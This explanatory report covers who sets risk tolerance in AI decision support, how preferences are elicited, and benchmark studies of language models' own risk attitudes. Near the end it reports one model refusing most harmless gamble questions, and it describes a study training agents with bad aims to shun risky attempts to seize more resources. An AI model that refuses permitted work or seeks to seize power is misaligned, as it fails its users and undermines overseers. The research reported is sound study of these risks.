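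Lenders and staff bear the company's risk along with its owners. If the company could absorb only a $300,000 loss before becoming insolvent, an $800,000 loss would leave its lenders up to $500,000 short, and its staff might lose their jobs. Shareholders with money in many companies might welcome a gamble that could ruin this one. The board therefore has to consider its legal duties and its agreements with lenders as well as the owners' appetite for risk.

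The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which it is now revising. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) states that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organizations should follow existing laws and industry guidelines, and where there are none, define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. However, NIST tells them to stop developing and using an AI system if its risks are unacceptable, for example because severe harm is already occurring.

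NIST also recognizes that the people an AI system harms aren't always its users. But its framework doesn't specify who inside an organization should set the tolerance, or when the organization may accept a risk that falls on outsiders. A company could document its tolerance carefully and still choose a level that suits managers but puts customers at risk.

### An official and the public

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent, and suspends payment when the estimate is above a threshold. Missing a fraudulent claim costs the agency $2,000, and wrongly suspending an honest claimant costs it $200 in paperwork. If the official in charge counts only these costs, the threshold is 200/(200 + 2,000), or about 9%. But an honest claimant who loses the payment may fall behind on rent. If that hardship counts as a further $3,000, the threshold rises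 to 3,200/(3,200 + 2,000), or about 62%.

If 1,000 claims each have a 20% probability of fraud, an agency using the lower threshold suspends them all, stopping about 200 frauds and cutting off about 800 honest people. With the higher threshold, it suspends none.

The claimants never agreed to either threshold, and the agency can't realistically get everyone's consent. A higher threshold lets more fraud through at taxpayers' expense, a lower one cuts off more honest claimants, and having no threshold also favors one group over the other. An official's authority to choose therefore has to come from somewhere else, normally legislation. A law might require the agency to prevent fraud and support people in need without specifying how many honest claimants it may cut off to stop one fraud. If nobody at the agency sets that number, the agency may end up using the software company's default.

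The official's personal tolerance is a poor substitute. Like the managers above, the official may be protecting a career, and newspapers may report a fraud that the agency missed, while a family that goes without food for a week attracts little attention. A public survey would help show what people value, but taxpayers greatly outnumber claimants, so a popular threshold could still burden claimants unfairly. The law may need to protect them whatever the majority prefers.

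A more defensible process would have the legislature, or a senior official acting under its authority, choose the threshold after hearing from claimants and taxpayers. The agency could then publish the threshold in terms both groups can understand. At the 9% threshold, for example, the agency would be willing to cut off ten honest claimants to stop one fraud. Claimants would also need a quick way to challenge a suspension, since even a legitimate threshold will produce mistakes.

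Public bodies don't always consult people before changing the risks they face. FDA's guidance on medical software affects how much unreviewed software doctors use on their patients. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA issued the January 6 version without first seeking public comment, which they consider unusual given the extent of the changes. People can comment now, but the guidance is already in use.

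Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits are classified as high-risk. Article 14, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

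These requirements aren't yet in force. Lawmakers set new dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards, among other problems. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

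Article 14 doesn't set a decision threshold or specify who should choose one, and it gives the people affected no role in oversight. An official at the benefits agency could have every power the article requires and still leave the threshold at 9%. Overriding the software would help a claimant whose case looked wrong, but the other honest claimants would still lose their payments until someone with authority over the threshold changed it.

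## Eliciting the risk tolerance

Once the designer knows who has the authority to accept a risk, someone has to find out how much risk that person will accept. Analysts call this elicitation, which means questioning people to put their beliefs or preferences into usable form. Few people could state their own ρ, so analysts ask them about gambles or mistakes and use a formula to convert the answers into a number. The methods are easy to run, but they often give different results for the same person.

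### Questions that produce a number

One approach is to ask for a certainty equivalent. Suppose the owner of the firm in the first section considers an even chance of receiving $100,000 or nothing. The designer asks what sure payment would be worth exactly as much. With the exponential formula, each answer implies a risk tolerance:

| Sure payment worth as much as the gamble | Implied ρ |
|---|---|
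| $20,000 | $30,000 |
| $25,000 | $41,000 |
| $30,000 | $56,000 |
| $35,000 | $78,000 |
| $40,000 | $122,000 |
| $45,000 | $248,000 |

Small differences in the answer produce large differences in ρ. An owner who hesitates between $30,000 and $40,000 could have a ρ anywhere from $56,000 to $122,000. The firm's project (an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $40,000) is worth accepting only if ρ is above about $71,000, so the owner's answer doesn't determine whether to accept it.

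Many people find it easier to choose between two options than to name an amount. The designer can give them a list in which each row offers the same gamble against a different sure payment, and look for the row where they switch from one to the other. The payments should be closest together where a small difference could change the decision. The project's break-even value corresponds to a sure payment of about $33,700, so a row at $34,000 will usually show whether the owner is above or below it.

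A well-known list of choices by the economists Holt and Laury varies the probabilities. In the version that Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60 and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of each option's higher payment rises from one in ten in the first row to certainty in the tenth. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier option at the fifth row. Someone who switches at the seventh has a ρ of between about $1.90 and $3.40. These values would be useless in a business system, because even at $3.40 the owner would have to refuse any gamble with an even chance of losing $3, however large the possible gain. The questions should therefore use stakes like those the system will handle.

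Another method is to have people pick their favorite from an ordered set of options. In a German survey that Clatterbuck and colleagues describe, people imagined that they had won €100,000 in a lottery and that a bank offered them an investment equally likely to double or halve in two years. They chose how much to invest, in steps of €20,000. If we ignore the delay, someone who chooses €40,000 has a ρ of between about €65,000 and €108,000.

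Howard's question is quicker: what is the largest X for which you would accept equal chances of winning X or losing X/2? The answer is roughly ρ. If t = exp(X/(2ρ)), the gamble has a certainty equivalent of zero when t + 1/t² = 2. The only solution above 1 is t ≈ 1.618, so X = 2ρ ln t ≈ 0.96ρ.

The German survey offers the same gamble as Howard's question, because money that may double or halve can gain its full amount or lose half of it. But the survey asks for the amount people like best, while Howard asks for the most they would accept. Under the exponential formula, the best amount is about 0.46ρ, so software that used the survey answer in place of Howard's would underestimate the person's risk tolerance by roughly half.

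For an alarm system, the designer can ask the decision-maker how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The answer is the error-cost ratio, which determines the decision threshold. The Polish clinic in the previous section asked its patients a similar question about bleeds and strokes.

The question has to be about borderline cases, because the overall ratio can hide inspections the decision-maker would reject. In the earlier factory example, inspecting all 350 machines would catch 100 breakdowns and involve 250 needless inspections, or 2.5 per breakdown. A manager who would accept up to three needless inspections per breakdown might approve. But the 200 machines with the lowest forecasts account for 160 of the needless inspections and only 40 of the breakdowns, or four per breakdown, so this manager should inspect only the other 150.

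### One owner, two answers

Suppose the owner works through the list of sure payments and prefers the gamble to a sure $34,000, but prefers a sure $40,000 to the gamble. Their ρ is then between $73,000 and $122,000. On that evidence, they should accept the project.

The designer then tries Howard's question. The owner would accept an even chance of winning $40,000 or losing $20,000, but not of winning $50,000 or losing $25,000. Multiplying each of the two winning amounts by 1.04 puts ρ between about $42,000 and $52,000, so the owner should now decline.

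No single ρ fits both sets of answers. Averaging the midpoints of the two ranges gives about $72,000, almost exactly the break-even value, so a slight change in either answer could reverse the advice. The answers may conflict because the list contained only gains, while Howard's question involved a loss, and many people mind losing money more than failing to gain it. Averaging would hide that possibility. The project could lose money too, which is a reason to give more weight to Howard's question. Until the owner has looked at the conflict, the designer should keep the whole range, from $42,000 to $122,000.

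### How far the methods disagree

This owner is invented, but real people's answers conflict too. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017), in *The risk elicitation puzzle*, gave 1,507 people six risk-taking tasks with real money at stake. Nobody was classified as risk-seeking on a task about inflating a virtual balloon, but 79% were on a card task. Only 13% of participants landed in the same category on all six tasks, compared with about 9% when the researchers shuffled the results at random.

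The tasks ranked people's boldness inconsistently. They might still have been useful if the rankings had agreed, but the correlations between tasks ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Differences in numerical skill didn't explain the inconsistency, and correcting for measurement error barely changed it. People also seemed to use different decision strategies in different tasks.

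*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people. The average correlation between measures was 0.17, so one measure typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* gives a common standard that measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more.

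People's answers were much more reliable when they rated their own willingness to take risks (estimated reliability 0.61) than when they chose between gambles (0.25). Differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well the measures agreed, even though unreliable tasks would be expected to disagree with each other. The measures may capture different things.

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend against calibrating AI with hypothetical gambles and prefer to start by asking people to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers to this question predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Banks' simple questions seem to work reasonably well too. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentivization in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, reports that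 the answers match clients' own accounts of their shareholdings "quite well".

A rating from 0 to 10 doesn't determine a ρ, though, so someone has to decide what each rating means. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' example, a traveler who answers 0 or 1 gets an AI assistant that has them arrive at the airport six hours before an international flight, and one who answers 9 or 10 arrives one hour before. A developer chose those hours, so if the traveler never sees them, the developer has set much of the risk tolerance.

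A person's willingness to take risks also varies from one part of life to another. The German survey found correlations of about 0.5 between people's willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and money. A general rating is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a system for investments should also ask about investment risk.

### Hypothetical and real choices

Nearly all the questions a designer asks will be hypothetical, and people may not know how they would act if the money were real. Holt and Laury tested this in 2002 by comparing people's choices between gambles with real payoffs to their choices between hypothetical ones. Participants were more cautious when the money was real. Raising the stakes made them more cautious still, but only when the payoffs were real. An owner who accepts a large loss in a questionnaire might therefore refuse it in practice.

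Later evidence conflicts with this. In *On the Role of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments* (2023), Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues tested private investors, professional investors and students on four standard tasks and found no significant difference between choices with and without real payments. *Payoff Scale Effects and Risk Preference Under Real and Hypothetical Conditions* (2008), an older survey of experiments, may help reconcile these results. It concludes that payment has large effects in some contexts and little effect in others. There is no widely accepted theory of which contexts those are.

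Experimenters can't ask people to risk their home or their company, so experiments don't test the largest decisions. For these, the designer can compare the owner's answers with the owner's past decisions. If an owner says they would risk $50,000 but has turned down every project that could lose more than $10,000, they should explain the difference before anyone relies on either figure.

Past behavior can also be a misleading guide to risk tolerance. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an AI may read too much into a person's records, for example by treating an option as rejected when the person never noticed it. The owner might have turned down those projects because the forecasts looked unreliable, in which case the refusals would not be evidence of their attitude to risk.

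### What it means to keep a constructed preference

Pedroni and colleagues suggest that people may construct their risk preferences while answering the questions. If so, letting the decision-maker keep the risk tolerance can't mean copying a number they already had in mind, because whoever writes the questions helps to shape that number. Even the range and order of the rows in a list may influence the answers, so an owner might express a higher risk tolerance if the list started at $30,000 than if it started at $10,000.

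A company's board doesn't need to have a number in mind for its risk tolerance before the elicitation, as long as it understands what it is adopting. The board's risk tolerance is a policy, and making policies is its job.

A patient or a saver is more personally affected by the result, and it is less clear which of their preferences the system should follow. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish the preferences people state, those that best explain their behavior, and those that would best serve their deepest values. A saver might say they can tolerate losses but sell in a panic whenever the market falls, and might care most about not depending on their children in old age. Each of these supports a different portfolio.

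A practical test of whether someone has kept control of their risk tolerance is to show them which choices it would lead to, and which a different value would lead to, and ask whether they still approve of it. A number can pass this test even if the questions used to elicit it helped shape it, but not if the person has never seen it in terms they understand.

But approval can be as easy to influence as the original answers. An owner might approve a low ρ when the system describes the losses it avoids, and a high ρ when the system describes the gains it captures. The designer can test for this by having the system present each value both favorably and unfavorably. If the owner approves whichever value is presented favorably, they have no settled preference between the two, and the system shouldn't present either as the owner's risk tolerance.

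The system can still give firm advice in some cases when the owner's risk tolerance is unsettled. For any ρ between $42,000 and $122,000, our owner should accept a project with these payoffs if its chance of success is above about 64%, and decline it if the chance is below about 41%. Between those two percentages, the system should show the owner how the advice depends on their risk tolerance and leave the decision to them.

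### What AI can learn by asking

AI can choose the next question, interview people and let them answer in their own words, or answer questions on their behalf. The evidence is most encouraging for AI that works from people's own choices between concrete outcomes.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026), 26 people compared pairs of possible results of a US heart transplant system. Each result combined six measures, such as the life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities. Participants chose the result they preferred or marked the pair as too close to call. After each answer, an algorithm ruled out sets of weights on the measures that didn't fit the person's answers and selected another pair. It needed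 17 to 74 questions per person, with an average of about 40.

Participants then answered ten more questions, chosen at random. The learned weights matched 75.8% of these answers exactly, or 80% if close calls are left out. Accuracy rose to 93.6% when the researchers also ignored any error in which the model rated the rejected result no more than 0.1 above the chosen one. That margin is generous, because a much smaller difference can separate two serious options. With the participants' average weights, the researchers' best transplant policy scored 0.441 and a simple policy of maximizing life years scored 0.430.

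Language models didn't improve on these results. For the 13 participants who had explained some of their choices, the weights matched 82.3% of answers. Language models given the same choices and explanations matched at most 79.2%, even when they were also given the weights. A designer may therefore do better to use a language model to phrase the questions and a simple formula to record the answers.

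This study measured how people trade off outcomes, but not their attitude to risk. Participants never chose between a sure result and a gamble, and the formula adds up the weighted measures. If the results of a policy were uncertain, ranking policies by their average score would be risk-neutral. The sample came from academic communities and excluded people who quit partway. They quit after about eight questions on average, so busier people might not finish.

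Open-ended interviews did much worse. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), an AI interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer. GPT-5 predicted 40.0% of the answers when given the full interview and 39.2% when given no information about the person. Choosing the most popular answer among the other participants would have scored 40.7%.

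Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 453 of the wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favored the person's choice over the alternatives. A more capable predictor couldn't recover information that the person never gave, but a better interviewer might have obtained it. The interviews did contain some information about personality. After reading the AI's follow-up questions and the replies, GPT-5 named a participant's self-reported personality type within two guesses 54% of the time, up from 33%.

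People can describe themselves accurately without revealing how they would decide. An owner might tell an interviewer that they are careful with money and hate owing anything to a bank, but that doesn't show whether they would accept an even chance of gaining $100,000 or losing $40,000. The study didn't include choices with stated probabilities, so it is only indirect evidence about risk tolerance. Still, it is a good reason to ask about specific gambles before inferring a ρ from a conversation. Su and colleagues also suggest asking about trade-offs that closely resemble the decision, and about what people have done rather than what they think they should do.

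### When AI answers for the person

Some systems save people time by having a language model read a description of what they want and answer the detailed questions for them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers were consistent with each other. They gave six models short descriptions of travelers' and renters' preferences, then asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms.

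Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $400 for one flight and $460 for another. If the flights cost $360 and $390, the second is the better deal by $30. If the model is asked how much the second flight's price would have to change to make the traveler indifferent between them, its answer should be an increase of $30. The researchers made 48 such comparisons for each model, repeating every question 15 times to average out random variation.

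The two ways of asking gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of the comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of the comparisons, they clearly favored different offers. Even the utilities that best fit all the answers had typical errors of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotel rooms.

Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, so their results don't show which way of asking comes closer to what people want. People are inconsistent too, perhaps as much as the models, but the system can ask a person who gives conflicting answers which one they stand by. If a model produced both answers, asking it to choose only reveals more about the model, whose own preferences may have influenced the answers. Ford and colleagues advise designers to check a model's judgments against real people's where possible.

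### Looking for contradictions

A better use of AI is to detect when a person's answers conflict. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing investments that keeps an estimate of the user's preferences and of the uncertainty in that estimate. It scores possible questions by how much each is expected to reduce uncertainty about the ranking of the portfolios. It also stores explicit rules, and if a user's choices favor a portfolio that breaks a rule they have stated, it can ask about the conflict.

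The system learned quickly in simulations. Its recommendations started an average of 0.278 below the best available portfolio on the simulated investors' utility scale, and the gap fell to 0.038 by the fifth question. Two earlier systems began with gaps of more than 0.65. Asking more questions didn't always help. For two of the five types of investor, the recommendations sometimes got worse after an early best.

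Another language model, rather than real people, played the investors, each of whom had a fixed utility function that the system was trying to recover. Real people may not have one, as the experiments above suggest, so the simulation left out the hardest part of the problem. The simulation shows that the system can recover a stable preference efficiently, but not how the system would handle someone who is still making up their mind.

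GUIDE's good start also came partly from data about other people. It uses a national survey of investors to form expectations about a new user from characteristics such as age and the assets they own. A developer can inspect and edit each expectation before the system uses it, which is an advantage over leaving the expectations implicit in a language model. But an older user might begin with a cautious profile before saying anything about risk. If that user stops after two questions, much of their estimated risk tolerance may reflect their age group rather than their answers. The system should therefore tell users what it assumed about them and which of their answers changed those assumptions.

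### A procedure for asking and confirming

The studies support giving AI the work of asking and checking, while the person supplies the answers and approves the result. For the firm's owner, it could go like this:

1. **Find where the answer matters.** The AI calculates which values of ρ would change the advice on the kinds of decisions the firm expects. For the project, the only such value is about $71,000, so the questions should concentrate on the area around it.

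2. **Ask in more than one way.** The owner answers the list of sure payments and Howard's question before seeing any suggested number. The amounts resemble the firm's real projects, and at least one question involves a loss. The owner can always answer "I'm not sure", because a forced choice would make the range look narrower than it is.

3. **Check for contradictions.** The AI converts each set of answers into a range and finds that the ranges don't overlap. It shows the owner the conflicting choices and asks what explains them. The owner may have misread a question and want to correct an answer. If they say that losing money is worse than missing a gain, that is a preference the system should respect, and a single ρ can't express it.

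4. **Show the consequences.** The AI describes what the lower and higher values would mean in practice. Suppose ten independent projects like this one come up over the next few years. Declining them all means giving up $300,000 on average. Accepting them all carries about a 5% chance of losing money overall, and in the worst case the firm loses $400,000. The AI gives both descriptions the same prominence and doesn't call either one sensible.

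5. **Confirm, revise or leave open.** The owner approves a value or a range, then answers a few reworded questions on another day. If the new answers agree, the system can use the result until the owner's circumstances change. If they don't, the system keeps the wider range and looks for options that suit all of it. A quarter share of the project, for example, would be worth about $4,000 to the owner at a ρ of $42,000 and about $6,200 at $122,000, so they could take that share without settling the question.

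## Measuring the AI model's own attitude to risk

The risk tolerance the owner approved makes no difference if the language model that writes the advice applies a different one. Advice to accept or decline the firm's project implies something about ρ, even without any mention of risk. The model can avoid this by describing the options without recommending one.

When nobody has told a model which trade-off to use, it applies a default risk attitude. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out that people who delegate choices to a model can't specify their preferences in advance for every decision the model will make. Some of the default is therefore likely to remain in any system where a language model makes recommendations.

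A designer can measure a model's default attitude to risk with the same gambles that analysts use on people. Models are easier to test in one respect, because a designer can ask the same question 50 times, each in a new conversation, and can then change the wording one word at a time.

### What the gambles show

The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study of nine main models by the research organization Rethink Priorities. In its basic question, the model chooses between a sure number of tokens, which have no use outside the game, and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The researchers varied the sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens and asked each version 50 times. They then fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount at which the model would choose each option half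 the time.

The gamble averages 10 tokens, but a risk-neutral model scores about 9.5 because the sure amounts are whole numbers. A model that chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but accepts a sure 10 switches somewhere between the two, and the curve places the switch halfway.

The researchers also asked each model to choose on behalf of a human user or another AI system, after estimating what that user or system would prefer. These are the certainty equivalents for a gamble averaging 10 tokens:

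| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

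When choosing for a user, Kimi K3 and Opus 5 would usually take a sure 9 tokens, while GPT-5.6 would gamble. Five models (Kimi, Opus, GLM, Gemini and Llama) reliably changed their choices depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were most cautious when the recipient was human. Giving the tokens a cash value made some models even more cautious. When the researchers said that each of the person's tokens was worth $10, Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by another 0.67 tokens, but GPT-5.6's didn't change.

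A model that is extra cautious on a user's behalf is guessing about someone it knows nothing about. An older study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025), suggests that such guesses can be too cautious. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, gender, education, income and city of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict their choices between lotteries. Both models predicted more cautious choices than the respondents had made. For respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, the predictions were worse when the prompts were in Chinese.

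### Stakes and wording

In a separate test, Mikaelson and colleagues used gambles that paid either half or one and a half times their average, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality throughout. The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose. The table shows how far each model's certainty equivalent fell below the average:

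| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| GPT-5.6 | About zero | About 8% |

No single risk tolerance, ρ, describes the behavior of Opus 5 or Gemini. Under the exponential formula, a 5% discount on the smallest gamble implies a ρ of about $25, while a 15% discount on the largest implies about $7.8 million. Someone with a ρ of $25 would value the largest gamble, which pays either $5 million or $15 million, at about $5,000,017. A company that tries out a model with $1,000 and then gives it the whole portfolio may therefore find that the model's attitude to risk has changed.

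The researchers also varied details that shouldn't matter. They changed the order of the options and the format of the answer, tried 37 rewordings, and added sentences such as one saying that a financial adviser would review the model's choice. The choices of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 barely changed. Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifted by 0.95 tokens when the order changed, and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared together or one at a time. The second shift is larger than the gap between its choices for itself and for a human.

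Opus 5 also varied more when the researchers repeated an identical question, with a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens against less than 0.04 for each of the other three. (One sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four, but on these measures a larger figure means less stability.)

### Realistic scenarios and refusals

Thirteen scenarios used realistic decisions instead of tokens. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one scenario, a pension fund for schoolteachers can either earn a sure 5.5% a year or take an even chance of earning 12% or 2%, which averages 7%. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly risk-averse in this scenario. In one reply to a version of this question, Opus 5 wrote that the gamble had the higher average but that a poor result could leave the fund unable to pay pensions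 it had promised. That is a sensible reason for caution, so departing from risk neutrality isn't necessarily a fault.

The model's caution varied less with the wording of the question when the scenario described what a bad outcome would trigger, such as the closure of a bridge. Rewording then moved the certainty equivalent by at most 6% of the range between the worst and best outcomes, compared with 15% to 24% when the scenario gave only a low number and left the model to judge how bad it was. A designer can therefore get more predictable advice by telling the model what a loss would cause.

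Claude Opus 5.5 refused so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. It refused every question about its own tokens and 69% of questions about a human's tokens when the tokens had no cash value. The researchers describe this as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing to answer isn't the same as choosing the safe option. Their evidence suggests that the wording set off a safety filter. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without human review, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Its attitude to risk is still largely unknown, and a system built on it might sometimes give no advice.

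### Why newer models are closer to risk-neutral

Among OpenAI's full-size models, the average certainty equivalent in the token game rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Mikaelson and colleagues also compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families. In every family except GLM, the newer model chose the option with the higher average more often.

Most of the older models stated the average, usually correctly, but then let something in the scenario outweigh it. Newer models more often base their choice directly on the calculation. Among replies that chose the option with the higher average, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This could also explain why newer models are more consistent, since rewording a question doesn't change the result of the calculation. However, this evidence comes from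 the models' written explanations, which may not describe what produced their choices.

If newer models do ignore the scenario, their steadiness has a drawback in decision support. A user might mention that a loss would force them to sell their home, and the model might still recommend the option with the higher average payoff.

### Where the other studies agree and conflict

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar division among 20 models. Models built for step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much as someone maximizing the average payoff would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options, whether the question described gains or losses, and whether they had to explain their choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest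 that training in mathematical reasoning causes much of the difference.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past results. Every model moved away from maximizing the average, and the conversational models moved furthest. Many decision support systems work from past results, so their designers should test the model on past results too.

Buchanan and Foster's results seem to conflict with the trend toward risk neutrality. They tested 12 models on pairs of investment portfolios, described by average return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary), and all 12 models were risk-averse. Their measure of risk aversion, β, varied almost fourfold across the models. Suppose one fund returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. Based on the fitted values, GPT-4o (β of about 0.007)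 would choose the first fund and GPT-4o mini (about 0.004) the second. A firm that switched from GPT-4o to the cheaper GPT-4o mini could get the opposite advice.

Three differences could explain the conflict. Buchanan and Foster tested mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They allowed only a one-letter answer with no reasoning first, and in the Rethink Priorities tests older models were more cautious when they had to answer immediately. Their questions were also about investing, the subject that made even GPT-5.6 cautious. The model's generation probably matters apart from reasoning, because GPT-5.6 was almost exactly risk-neutral in the token game with its built-in reasoning mode off. None of these studies varies all three factors together, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

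### Changing the attitude by prompting or training

The easiest way to change a model's attitude to risk is to tell it to be cautious or bold. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gave small models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 22.7 with a plain prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one. Giving the models a specific risk attitude was harder. Showing them up to 40 choices made by someone with a specific utility function did not make them better at choosing as that person would.

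A written description that includes the formula seems to work better, at least on newer models. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted AI agents with bad aims to prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating over a risky attempt to seize more. When the prompt described an agent with the exponential utility function and a ρ of $100, all four models they tested largely followed the description.

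The researchers then trained the models to behave the same way without the prompt. On the standard questions, two Gemma models came close to matching their prompted versions, while two Qwen models improved much less. The training also made the larger Gemma model too cautious on every question near the break-even point and strengthened all four models' preference for immediate rewards.

The description was about the agent's own resources, but some of the caution carried over to choices about a user's money. That is a problem for decision support because a developer who makes a model cautious for safety reasons could unintentionally change the advice it gives customers.

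Training can be more precise on a narrow task. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model toward β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045, then measured 0.000087 and 0.00456 on portfolios it hadn't seen. Models trained with Wang and colleagues' best method made the same choice as the target person on 85% to 98% of new two-option questions. The training mostly affected the models' answers about financial risk, with smaller changes on health, ethics and social life.

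Other methods act on the model while it runs. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) describes averaging the difference between a model's internal activity on words about risk and on words about safety, then adding that average to its activity as it answers. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies selling the leading models don't normally provide. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model with an adjustable level of risk aversion. The setting controls how strongly the model avoids rare but severely harmful text, so it isn't a substitute for a user's financial risk tolerance.

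For most decision support systems, a prompt is a better place to start than training, because it can state each user's risk tolerance and a reviewer can read it. Ordinary training gives the model the same attitude to risk for every user. The designer still has to check that the model follows the prompt.

### Whether gambles predict real advice

Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does in practical tasks. Nearly all their gambles had even odds, so the results are weak evidence of how a model treats a 1% chance of ruin. Most of Opus 5's caution also did not show up in simple gambles. Its choices in the token game were close to those predicted from its answers to purely numerical gambles, but it was more cautious than predicted in nine of the thirteen realistic scenarios.

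Some evidence suggests that a model's attitude to risk carries over between practical tasks. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) had six models fly a simulated drone, assess emergency patients and invest money. They asked each model how risky the situation was before asking what it would do, so they could separate its estimate of the risk from its willingness to accept it. Five of the six models ranked almost the same from cautious to bold in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

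A stable ranking helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show whether any of them matches a particular owner's ρ. Two models could rank in the same order in every task and both take far more risk than the owner would accept.

Models that look alike on simple gambles can behave differently in poker. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play against copies of themselves. GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, played between 18% and 23%. When the cost of playing rose, most models entered fewer hands, but Gemini hardly changed. Slightly later GPT and Gemini models both score close to risk-neutral when choosing tokens for themselves. However, poker doesn't separate a model's attitude to risk from its judgment of the cards,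 and GPT-5.4 may have played more hands because it rated its cards more highly.

A gamble test is a good way to reject a model. If a model doesn't follow a stated risk tolerance in a simple gamble, there is little reason to trust it with a complicated decision. A model that passes still needs testing on the cases it will handle.

### Whether a risk-neutral default is neutral between users

Risk neutrality treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which suits people who can easily absorb a loss. A developer who knows nothing about the user may still think it the fair choice, because it is predictable and seems free of opinion.

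Suppose, for example, that a house worth $300,000 has a 1 in 500 chance of burning down this year, and insuring it costs $900. The average loss is $600, so a risk-neutral adviser would tell every owner to go without insurance. That advice suits a property company with a ρ of $1 million, because under the exponential formula the insurance is worth only about $700 to it. But the insurance is worth about $3,700 to a family with a ρ of $100,000, and going without it would leave them exposed to a loss they can't afford.

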